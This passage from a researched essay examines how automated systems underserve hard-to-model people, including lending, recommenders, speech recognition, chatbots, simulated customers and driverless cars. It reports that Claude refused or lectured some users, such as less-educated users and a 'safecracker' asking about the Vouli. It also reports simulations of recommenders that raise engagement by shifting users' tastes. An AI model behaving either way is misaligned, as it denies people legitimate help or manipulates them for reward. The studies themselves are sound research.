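The evidence from real people is more limited. The researchers built ten autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the mix of dialects and the training method. They asked 1,000 paid workers to each retype tweets using one of the systems, rate it, and say whether they would keep using it. No workers actually left. The researchers fed the answers into the model and simulated the later rounds, because a full online experiment would have cost too much. A training method that concentrates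 on the examples with the largest errors raised the simulated share of African-American English users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other users.

The loop also depends on people having an alternative to the system. A man with dysarthria who relies on voice control may put up with a bad recogniser, or change how he speaks to suit it, in which case the company's logs no longer contain his ordinary speech. A developer can break the loop by keeping old recordings or paying for new ones.

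### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A system can also lose data on people by turning them away. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only by hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes this as the problem of selective labels, where "labels" are the known outcomes that a system learns from. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other instances in medical testing, child welfare and financial audits. In Tucker's equation, a refused applicant may have a complete *X* but has no *Y*.

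Selective labels make some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose a lender earns $150 on each loan that is repaid and loses $600 on each default, so it breaks even when 20 per cent of borrowers default. If it believes that 10 per cent of casual workers default and the true figure is 30 per cent, it will lend to them, lose money and correct its estimate. If it believes the figure is 30 per cent when it is really 10, it will refuse them all and never discover the mistake. This is particularly bad for groups with few records, because estimates based on a handful of cases are often far too high or far too low, and the lender corrects only the ones that are too low.

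Testing the model on past loans won't reveal the mistake, because those records contain only people the lender accepted. Many lenders use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from accepted applicants, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). This is reasonable when the lender has accepted plenty of people similar to those it rejected, but it is least reliable for groups the lender has nearly always refused.

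The lender could instead accept some people it would reject based on its model, which researchers call exploration. On its pessimistic estimate, the lender expects to lose 0.3 × $600 − 0.7 × $150 = $75 on each loan to a casual worker, or $7,500 on 100 trial loans. If the true default rate is 10 per cent, the lender instead earns about $7,500 and learns that casual workers are profitable customers. If the pessimistic estimate is right, the lender loses about $7,500 and about 30 borrowers default.

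The trial can harm those borrowers, who may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Other customers may pay higher interest rates as a result. The lender might not keep the benefit, because borrowers who repay can take their new good record to a cheaper rival. Each lender therefore has some reason to wait for another to run the trial, which is an argument for public funding.

Exploration is less risky in hiring than in lending, because the firm stands to lose an interview instead of a loan. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares a résumé-screening algorithm that explores with a conventional one and with a firm's existing practice. The study used old records instead of assigning the screening methods at random, which would have been the ideal test. It therefore had a selective labels problem of its own, because there were no outcomes for applicants the firm never interviewed.

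### Predictions that change what they predict

Even when a lender makes the loan, its prediction can affect whether the borrower repays. A borrower the model rates as risky may have to pay more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative (*Performative Prediction*, 2020).

As an example, suppose a group's default rate is

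*default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted rate*

A lender that starts by predicting a 20 per cent default rate will see 14 per cent of borrowers default. If it retrains and predicts 14 per cent, it will see 11.6 per cent. After several more rounds it settles at 10 per cent, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and they worked out when retraining leads to one. Roughly, people must not react too strongly to the predictions. If the multiplier in the example were above 1 instead of 0.4, each retraining would move the lender's prediction and the outcome further apart.

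The stable prediction looks faultless in the lender's records because it predicts that 10 per cent will default, and 10 per cent do. But only 6 per cent would default if the lender treated the whole group as safe. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor is close to performatively stable if it passes a demanding test of being right on average across many groups, using data it has influenced. Passing that test therefore doesn't show that the predictor's influence is good.

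*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from the best available. In the lending example, we can measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable prediction of 10 per cent, the error is 0.09. If the lender predicts zero, 6 per cent default and the error is only 0.06. The prediction of zero is false, but it leads more borrowers to repay, which makes them easier to predict and also happens to be good for them.

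Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish learning, in which a firm fits its model to people as they are, from steering, in which it moves people towards behaviour that suits the firm. A video platform, for instance, might reward creators for consistency because their audiences would then be "easier to predict and monetize". They define a firm's performative power as

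*P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]*

where *z(u)* is a person's current data, *z_f(u)* is what the data would become if the firm took action *f*, and *E* is the expected value. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives the example of a traffic service, whose power is the extent to which it can shift traffic by changing its published forecasts.

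Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering people, so a firm with almost none can do little better than learn to predict people as they are. In a simplified market where people adjust their behaviour to get a better result, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. By the same reasoning, steering should be easiest with people who depend on a single service.

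### Do recommenders make their users more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media companies already steer people in this way, even if nobody intends it. A recommender set to maximise clicks gets more of them from users whose choices it can predict, and what it shows people can change what they like. Russell concludes that it will learn to make users more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

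If the argument is right, people with unusual tastes are under pressure to become more ordinary, or at least more consistent. They are also harder to serve. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) found that users who often choose obscure items tend to be less predictable than other users and to differ more from one another.

The main weakness of the argument is that changing people's tastes is probably much harder than catering to them. Catering to them works well. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a model of viewers' choices on Netflix to estimate that viewing would fall by 12 per cent if the company recommended titles by popularity alone, and by 4 per cent if it went back to an older method of personalisation. A gain from altered tastes would arrive later and could easily be hard to distinguish from random variation. A recommender trained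 only to get the next click is also not rewarded for making later clicks easier to get.

The proofs about performative power limit how much a firm could gain from steering, but they don't show that any recommender does it. Simulations provide a little more evidence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They built a very simple test in which a program had to guess two random numbers. The best guess for each was zero, but a bad guess at one made the other less variable in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't learn to exploit this. Programs often did learn to exploit it under population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and repeatedly replaces the worst with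 copies of the best.

Training a program to maximize only its immediate reward was not always a safeguard. In three of five runs of a related test, a standard learning method intended to do this kept choosing the action that brought more reward later. Krueger and colleagues traced this to a correlation between the program's successive actions, so the behavior did not require planning ahead.

They then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return, much as in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed the users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically remained. The faster change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly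 good before it can gain from changing its users. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can speed it up.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) simulated people whose tastes could drift. People with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards such tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement, while a short-sighted one pushed them less and scored 5.71. Judged by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes lowered the long-term recommender's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score by the original tastes to 6.21. The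 researchers chose a set-up in which manipulation would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated 24 rounds of recommendation and retraining, using real shopping data from Amazon and listening data from the music service Last.fm. Each simulated user's choices became steadily less varied. Users also became much more alike in the Amazon simulation, but not in the Last.fm one.

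Experiments with real users show that recommenders change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. They also began to follow more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and the researchers think this is partly because people keep following the accounts it led them to. Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties, which counts somewhat against Russell's claim about extremism, though seven weeks may be too short to see such an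 effect.

People's behaviour also changes the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran to help moderate content. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, so it stayed changed for longer than the platform intended, and people's engagement remained higher after the campaign ended.

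The largest experiment goes against the idea that better recommenders narrow what people watch. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender while the others received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues favour the explanation that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about other titles, and a better one needs less data. They cite Tucker's work on sparse data and conclude that the disadvantage of having little data shrinks as algorithms mature. But the most obscure titles hardly benefited, because there was still little data about them and they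 had few potential viewers. All the researchers worked for Netflix, and they compared a good recommender with a slightly better one rather than with no recommender.

None of these three experiments measured whether individual users became easier to predict. A platform could test this directly by randomly assigning people to different recommenders for a year, then showing everyone the same random selection of items and comparing how well one fixed model predicts their choices in each group. Without such a test, Russell's argument describes a plausible incentive, but his claim that this incentive is already reshaping society goes well beyond the evidence.

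### Surroundings that suit the machine

Engineers can also make prediction easier by changing the places where a system works. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls this "enveloping", after the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher cleans plates without understanding kitchens because its makers built a closed box around a simple machine. Floridi argued that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings had become more suitable for them, not because they had become intelligent. Better prediction has surely contributed a good deal since then, but people may still have to adjust to the technology, as he warned, because that is the best or only way to make it work.

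Enveloping can also protect people. *AI and the path to envelopment* recommends keeping AI systems within limited physical or virtual environments where they can work without harming anyone. A motorway closed to cyclists is a good envelope for a lane-keeping car. The same approach on an ordinary street would mean removing the cyclists or making them easier for a car to detect.

Governments have long done something similar with records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott describes how states made their subjects "legible" by introducing surnames, censuses, uniform languages and standard measures. These made large-scale administration possible, but often suppressed local differences and knowledge. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine learning now makes people legible in much the same way. A casual worker becomes legible by taking wages through a bank or an app instead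 of in cash. This may help the worker get a loan, but it also exposes more of their life to companies and officials.

The bicycle transmitter is an attempt to make cyclists easier for cars to detect. Bicycle Retailer's *Ford, Trek and Tome show bicycle-to-vehicle communication system at CES* (2018) reports that the bicycle maker Trek and Tome Software showed a system that lets bicycles and vehicles communicate at a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2018. At the same event, Ford announced a wider network to link cars with bicycles, pedestrians' devices and road signs. BikeRadar's *Trek wants bikes to talk to cars* explains that the technology could go into bicycle lights, cycle computers or a phone app. Volvo had proposed a connected helmet in 2014.

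Detection was poor enough at the time to make this attractive. Boing Boing's *Self-driving cars face a huge challenge in detecting bicycles* reports that Deep3DBox, then one of the best image-analysis programs, detected only 74 per cent of bicycles in tests. The program correctly estimated the orientation of 88 per cent of cars but only 59 per cent of bicycles. These figures are old and come from a program that used camera images, so they are weak evidence of how today's driverless cars behave around cyclists.

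The best argument for transmitters is that a radio signal can reach a car when a camera's view is blocked. Ford later developed an app that uses a phone's Bluetooth signal, which can reveal a cyclist behind a building or another vehicle, according to Cycling Weekly's *Ford is developing a Covid-style road safety app*. The app would also be cheap, since many cyclists already carry a suitable phone. Nine companies, including Trek, Specialized, Ford and Bosch, later planned a consortium to write a common standard, according to road.cc.

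Critics object that cars should not need transmitters to detect cyclists. Eden (2018), in *Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safe Until They Can Detect Bikes*, summarises an article by Christina Bonnington, who accepts that transmitters could be useful in the dark, in rain or on blind corners, but argues that a self-driving car has to cope with everyone on the road, connected or not. Some cyclists have no smartphone, and others don't want a device that tracks them. The League of Michigan Bicyclists' *B2V Tech* (2022) warns that, unless the law required transmitters, riders without them would be far more likely to go unnoticed. It also quotes the historian Peter Norton, who fears that drivers will pay less attention if they think the car is watching for cyclists.

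A transmitter helps only if the car can receive its signal. If 30 per cent of cyclists and 40 per cent of cars had the equipment, and they met at random, the transmitter would work in 12 per cent of encounters. Even before the equipment is common, an insurer or a court might ask after a crash why the cyclist wasn't carrying a transmitter, although the car's maker chose to rely on one.

Transmitters could also weaken developers' incentive to improve the cameras. Suppose a car's cameras miss 2 per cent of cyclists, and an upgrade would halve that. Without transmitters, the upgrade lowers the share of all cyclists missed by 1 percentage point. If 80 per cent of cyclists carry transmitters that the car detects perfectly, the upgrade lowers that share by only 0.2 points. A developer who goes by average error would then have less reason to pay for the upgrade, and skipping it would leave cyclists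 without transmitters less safe.

There are ways to use the technology without putting the burden on cyclists. Tome built a prototype road sign, nicknamed "Mr. Blinky", that used cameras and LiDAR to look for cyclists and flashed to warn drivers. Such a sign could also radio cars about a cyclist who has no transmitter. The driverless-car company Argo AI worked with the League of American Bicyclists on guidelines that put the responsibility on developers. Under the guidelines, developers should treat cyclists as a separate class of object, continually test situations involving cyclists, and make the car slow down when its predictions of what a cyclist will do are uncertain.

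## Controlled tests of speech recognition and AI assistants

Researchers can measure how badly real systems serve people who are hard to model. They give several systems the same recordings or questions and compare how many errors each system makes for different groups.

### Eight transcription services and eight speakers

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Ali Alsayegh and Tariq Masood tested eight commercial services on TORGO recordings of eight speakers, five with cerebral palsy and three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease. The test, run on 17 and 18 September 2025, used 732 utterances of at least three words each. Four of the services were conventional speech recognisers, and the other four were multimodal language models, which accept sound as well as text and might infer an unclear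 word from patterns in language.

The table shows each service's average word error rate for the speakers TORGO classes as mild (two), moderate (two) and severe (four).

| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
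| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

The leading services got 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong for the mild speakers, about the same as for typical speech. For the severe speakers, every service got more than half the words wrong. Of these transcripts, 10 per cent had no errors and 28 per cent reached the maximum error rate of 100 per cent. Alsayegh and Masood capped the rate because a service that adds words can push it far above 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

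The language models' ability to guess from context gave them no advantage in transcribing speakers with severe dysarthria. Guessing sometimes produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost." A reader who sees only the transcript cannot tell that it is wrong. Of the 1,857 transcripts with at least half their words wrong, only 23 kept most of the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

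Eight speakers are enough to show that a serious failure exists, but not how many people it affects. AssemblyAI's error rate was 36 per cent for one severe speaker and 65 per cent for another. Without the second speaker, its average for severe dysarthria would be 46 per cent, so the finding that every service gets most words wrong for this group depends on one person. The steep rise in errors with severity is better supported, because every service did worse on each of the severe speakers than on either of the moderate ones. But the rise is partly true by definition, since speakers whom people struggle to understand are likely to be classed as severe.

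The test may also overstate how well the services work. The speakers wore headsets in a laboratory, and TORGO has been public for over a decade, so some of the companies may have trained on it. On the other hand, Alsayegh and Masood left out one-word commands such as "stop", which may be easier to recognise when a device expects only a few possible commands. The companies have also updated their models since September 2025, and the newer ones may do better.

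The gap probably arises both because dysarthric recordings are scarce and because the speakers with severe dysarthria differed so much from one another. Some of the error may also be noise. Asking people who know the speakers to transcribe the same recordings would help show how much. If a speaker's sister understands 95 per cent of the words, the recordings contain information that the services are failing to use.

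### Why an instruction helped some models

Alsayegh and Masood also gave the four multimodal models three versions of written instructions. The longest explained that the speech was dysarthric and might be slurred, and asked for a word-for-word English transcript without guesses. The second omitted the sentence about guessing, and the shortest asked only for a word-for-word English transcript. For severe dysarthria, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 60.1 per cent to between 52.9 and 54.5 per cent, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66 to about 55 per cent. The shortest version worked almost as well as the longest. The two Gemini models did not improve on severely dysarthric speech.

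The difference seems to come mainly from responses in the wrong language. Without instructions, GPT-4o responded in a language other than English to 38 of the 284 severe utterances, and GPT-4o Mini to 54. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became "Lygau mae sawl bacyns." Any of the instructions reduced these cases to eleven or fewer. The Gemini models made this mistake at most twice, so reminding them to write in English could make little difference.

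A rough calculation suggests that this explains much, but not all, of the improvement. The instructions prevented at least 27 of GPT-4o's foreign-language transcripts. If the error rate on each fell from 100 per cent to the new average of about 53 per cent, the overall rate would fall by 27 × 47 ÷ 284, or about 4.5 points, compared with the actual fall of 7.2 points.

This part of the gap was due to neglect, since a one-sentence instruction removed it without any new recordings. The remaining errors, on more than half the words, are much harder to attribute to neglect. The longest instruction helped GPT-4o but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on moderate dysarthria from 22.5 to 27.1 per cent.

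### Uneven progress

Speech recognition has improved more slowly for people with dysarthria than for people with typical speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lowest error rates fell fivefold for typical speech and threefold for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023. Whether the gap widened depends on the measure. If the rates had begun at 10 per cent for typical speech and 60 per cent for dysarthric speech, they would have ended at 2 and 20 per cent. The difference would have shrunk from 50 percentage points to 18, but the error rate for dysarthric speech would have gone from six times the rate for typical speech to ten times.

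Upgrading to a newer speech recognition model can make transcripts less accurate for people with speech disabilities. Zheng and colleagues tested several versions of OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with speech disabilities, about three-quarters of which came from people with Parkinson's disease. On the first test set, the word error rate was 14.97 per cent for Whisper large-v2 and 21.06 per cent for its successor, large-v3. On the second, the rates were 17.82 and 22.81 per cent.

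The newer version kept about as much of the meaning as the older one, though. The two versions scored 75.85 and 75.89 on the second set, on a scale the researchers had fitted to human judgements of whether a transcript conveys what the speaker meant. The upgrade would therefore matter more to someone dictating a legal document than to someone texting a friend. Word error rates also depend on what counts as correct. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) found in *What Counts as an Error?* that the ranking of eleven models on stuttered speech changed when the reference transcript included the speaker's repetitions.

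Zheng and colleagues think a shortage of data is one of the main causes of the slower progress. Until 2023, the largest public English collection of speech by people with speech disabilities that was suitable for repeatable training and testing held 22 hours, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of general audio. A result from the project's own challenge supports their explanation. The best team cut the error rate to 8.11 per cent after training on new recordings of people with speech disabilities.

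In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black Americans and 19 per cent for white Americans, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts. The gap persisted when people from both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the part of each system that interprets sounds. Later researchers found that grammatical features also cause errors, including the "be" that some Black Americans use for habitual actions.

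Recognisers have changed a great deal since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine speech models and found that Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) also describes lasting gaps between standard and minority varieties of English.

Difficulty is a weak excuse here, because there are tens of millions of Black Americans and recording them needn't take more effort or money than recording anyone else. If their speech is rare in the training data, that is because of how companies collected the data. A fair test would be to add a few thousand hours of their speech and see whether the gap closes.

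### Do AI assistants give some people worse answers?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can misunderstand what people write, or it can understand them correctly but give a worse answer because of who they seem to be.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether a model's answers change with what it is told about the user. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about science and 817 about common misconceptions. They asked each question both on its own and after a short biography of an invented user, who might have little education or speak English as a second language.

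On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native speaker. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear only with Claude, and GPT-4's drop was small enough to be chance. Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. GPT-4 hardly ever refused anyone. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

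A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain these results. Claude often answered a question correctly for one user and withheld the answer from another, so it evidently had the knowledge. It also served less educated users worse than users with no biography, even though it had more information about them, which is the reverse of Tucker's algorithmic exclusion.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training from human ratings may be the cause. Raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that agree with their misconceptions, and developers may discourage models from saying things that could mislead someone. They did not test either idea. They also concede that language models wrote most of the biographies and tend to produce caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Few people give a chatbot their biography, although assistants that remember past conversations may gather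 similar information over time.

Later work suggests that a mismatch between the person and the question can affect answers more than the person's low status. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put one-line descriptions of the user before factual questions from five datasets. Claude Sonnet 3 answered 40 per cent of biomedical questions correctly with no description, 31 per cent when the description implied a low reading level, and 18 per cent when it was random and unrelated to the question. In one example, a model told a professional swimmer from Colombia that a question about the inventor of the hovercraft did not seem related to the swimmer's background. In another, a model refused to tell a "skilled safecracker" which country calls its parliament the Vouli, saying that safecracking is illegal.

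Experts could also get worse answers. On trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 3 was slightly less accurate for people described as leading authorities (84 per cent) than for people described as beginners (86 per cent). Random descriptions lowered its accuracy to 60 per cent, from 88 per cent with no description. This may be because the model had seldom seen such combinations of person and question. If so, people with unusual interests for their background could get worse answers than people whose questions are typical of their background. But rarity is not the whole explanation, because the model did even worse for people described as gullible (49 per cent), whom it often lectured instead of answering, and for descriptions designed to make it fail, such as that of a conspiracy theorist (42 per cent).

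The problem was smaller in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which got 53 per cent of the biomedical questions right with no description of the user and 51 per cent for a user with a low reading level. Random descriptions still cut its score to 44 per cent. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that when told to take on a social identity, newer models usually refuse fewer harmless requests than older ones, but newer versions of Google's Gemma refuse more.

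People's writing style alone can also affect the answers they get. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on questions written in the styles of different invented people. Of the traits it examined, low education had the most significant effect on performance, and even the newest and largest models were affected.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to identify which features of weak English matter. They took real requests that Chinese users had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into several English versions. The versions differed in idea development, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and spelling and punctuation, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 openly available models.

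The models tended to copy poor organisation and a limited vocabulary into their replies, but not spelling or grammar mistakes. This is a problem for people who want help because their English is weak. Each extra point on one of the scales went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, out of five, so going from the bottom of a scale to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

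Missing information may explain part of this gap. A request with poorly developed ideas may leave out something the model needs, and the judge scored each reply against a good translation that the model never saw. The study's comparison of requests with similar meanings only partly supports this explanation, because better spelling and vocabulary still went with better replies. Better grammar, however, went with slightly worse ones. The judge was a language model whose scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores, and no actual learners of English wrote the requests. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens have shown that models are sensitive to weak English, but how much worse the replies are for real learners is still uncertain.

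Whether switching from English to another language helps may depend on the language and the subject. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models answered open-ended questions worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. But *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no overall difference between Persian and English when four leading models of October 2025 answered questions in electrical and computer engineering. Equations and many technical terms look the same in both languages, which probably made Persian less of a handicap than it would be in a conversation about a tenancy dispute.

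Even in the exam test, up to a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong when the language changed. If 10 per cent of answers go from right to wrong in Persian and another 10 per cent do the reverse, the average stays the same, but a student who asks one question in Persian has a one-in-ten chance of losing a correct answer.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Companies increasingly use AI agents, which answer questions and carry out tasks such as changing an order. Testing an agent on real customers is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. A popular test called τ-bench does this for an online shop and an airline. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as to exchange one item and cancel another, then chats with the agent. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the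 customer any information the task requires.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people, who followed the same instructions on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models the researchers tried as customers, up to 77.8 per cent of the time.

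Simulated customers were easier to serve because they were more cooperative. They tended to volunteer their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a real customer might just say that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of real customers' messages, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent. Real customers were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, while simulated ones calmly tried another approach.

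Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the customer gives all the details at the start, and 50 per cent of the time when it has to ask for them. If 90 per cent of simulated customers give all the details, its score in the test is

*0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%*

If only 40 per cent of real customers do so, its success rate in use is

*0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%*

A second agent, which is better at asking questions, might succeed 76 per cent of the time with complete details and 70 per cent without them. It would score 75.4 per cent in the test and 72.4 per cent with real people. A developer who relied on the simulation would choose the first agent, although the second is much better for customers. This would mostly harm people who explain themselves badly, forget their order number or don't know which details matter.

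The difference between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent may overstate the problem, because τ-bench's scoring is crude. People considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the test marked as failures. An agent may, for instance, have found a good solution that the test's designers didn't anticipate. If a real customer accepts such a solution, the agent's score can fall, which won't happen with a simulated customer who sticks to the script. People also judged a third of the official successes to be failures or only partial successes.

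Simulated customers also represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to chat with an agent based on GPT-4o. They chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to those it had always completed, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design.

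With white Americans who spoke standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, so the simulation was about right for them on average. With Black Americans who spoke African American English, it succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 per cent for the white group and 33.4 per cent for the Black group, though the older Black group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

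On some tasks, the agent did better with Americans than with simulated customers. It succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers. Some of this difference is probably luck in how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times, and an agent that succeeds one time in five has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks in the hardest group were merely difficult. Luck is a poorer explanation for the results on tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, because its success rate with Americans was only 39 per cent.

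Telling a simulated customer to be less polite is not always enough to make it more realistic. Seshadri and colleagues found that such instructions could reduce the mismatch for some groups. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote more detailed instructions based on their findings, some of the model's habits became more human while its overall resemblance to real customers got worse. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. A language model tends to write what is likely, so it may be least convincing when it plays customers who behave unusually.

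Real customers leave out details that the agent needs, which explains part of the difference between its results with real and simulated customers. The reason it did worse with Black participants is less clear. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an order for the wrong item, in 39 per cent of Black participants' tasks and 25 per cent of white participants' tasks. It may have misread a dialect that was scarce in its training data, or the two groups may have interpreted the written instructions differently. Researchers could test these explanations by rewriting the Black participants' messages in standard English, without adding information, and checking whether the agent makes fewer mistakes.

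## Road tests and crash records: cyclists, pedestrians and driverless cars

In 2017, driverless cars looked likely to serve cyclists as badly as speech recognisers serve people with severe dysarthria. In *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem*, Fairley quotes Steven Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who called bicycles "probably the most difficult detection problem" for these cars. Nine years later, the driverless taxis with the most complete crash records are in far fewer cyclist-injury collisions per mile than human drivers are.

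### Why bicycles looked so hard

The program Deep3DBox found 89 per cent of cars but only 74 per cent of bicycles in the same set of road photographs, so it missed bicycles more than twice as often. A car is a big block, whereas a bicycle has little mass, comes in many shapes and colours, and often has bags hanging from it. The training photographs also showed far more cars than bicycles.

Once a car has detected a cyclist, it still has to predict where the cyclist will go. A cyclist riding at 15 miles an hour covers about 13 metres in two seconds. If the car misjudges the rider's direction by 30 degrees, its prediction will be off by almost 7 metres to one side, about the width of two traffic lanes. Deep3DBox was also poor at judging which way a bicycle was facing, and even a correct judgement doesn't help much if the rider suddenly turns.

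The test was a poor guide to how a whole car would perform, because it used single photographs, while a driverless car sees the same cyclist many times a second. A program that missed 26 per cent of bicycles in each picture would miss the same one five times running about once in 840 cases if its mistakes were independent. The real rate would be higher, because a bicycle that is half hidden in one picture is probably half hidden in the next. Most test cars also had LiDAR and radar, and Jana Košecká, who worked on Deep3DBox, told Fairley that companies with large private collections of road images were already getting better results.

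### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. On its safety page, Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. The total includes some types of crash not listed separately.

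| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All injury crashes | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |

Cyclists are rare in traffic and hard to predict, yet the reduction in crashes is slightly larger for them than it is overall. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that automated systems neglect people who are hard to model.

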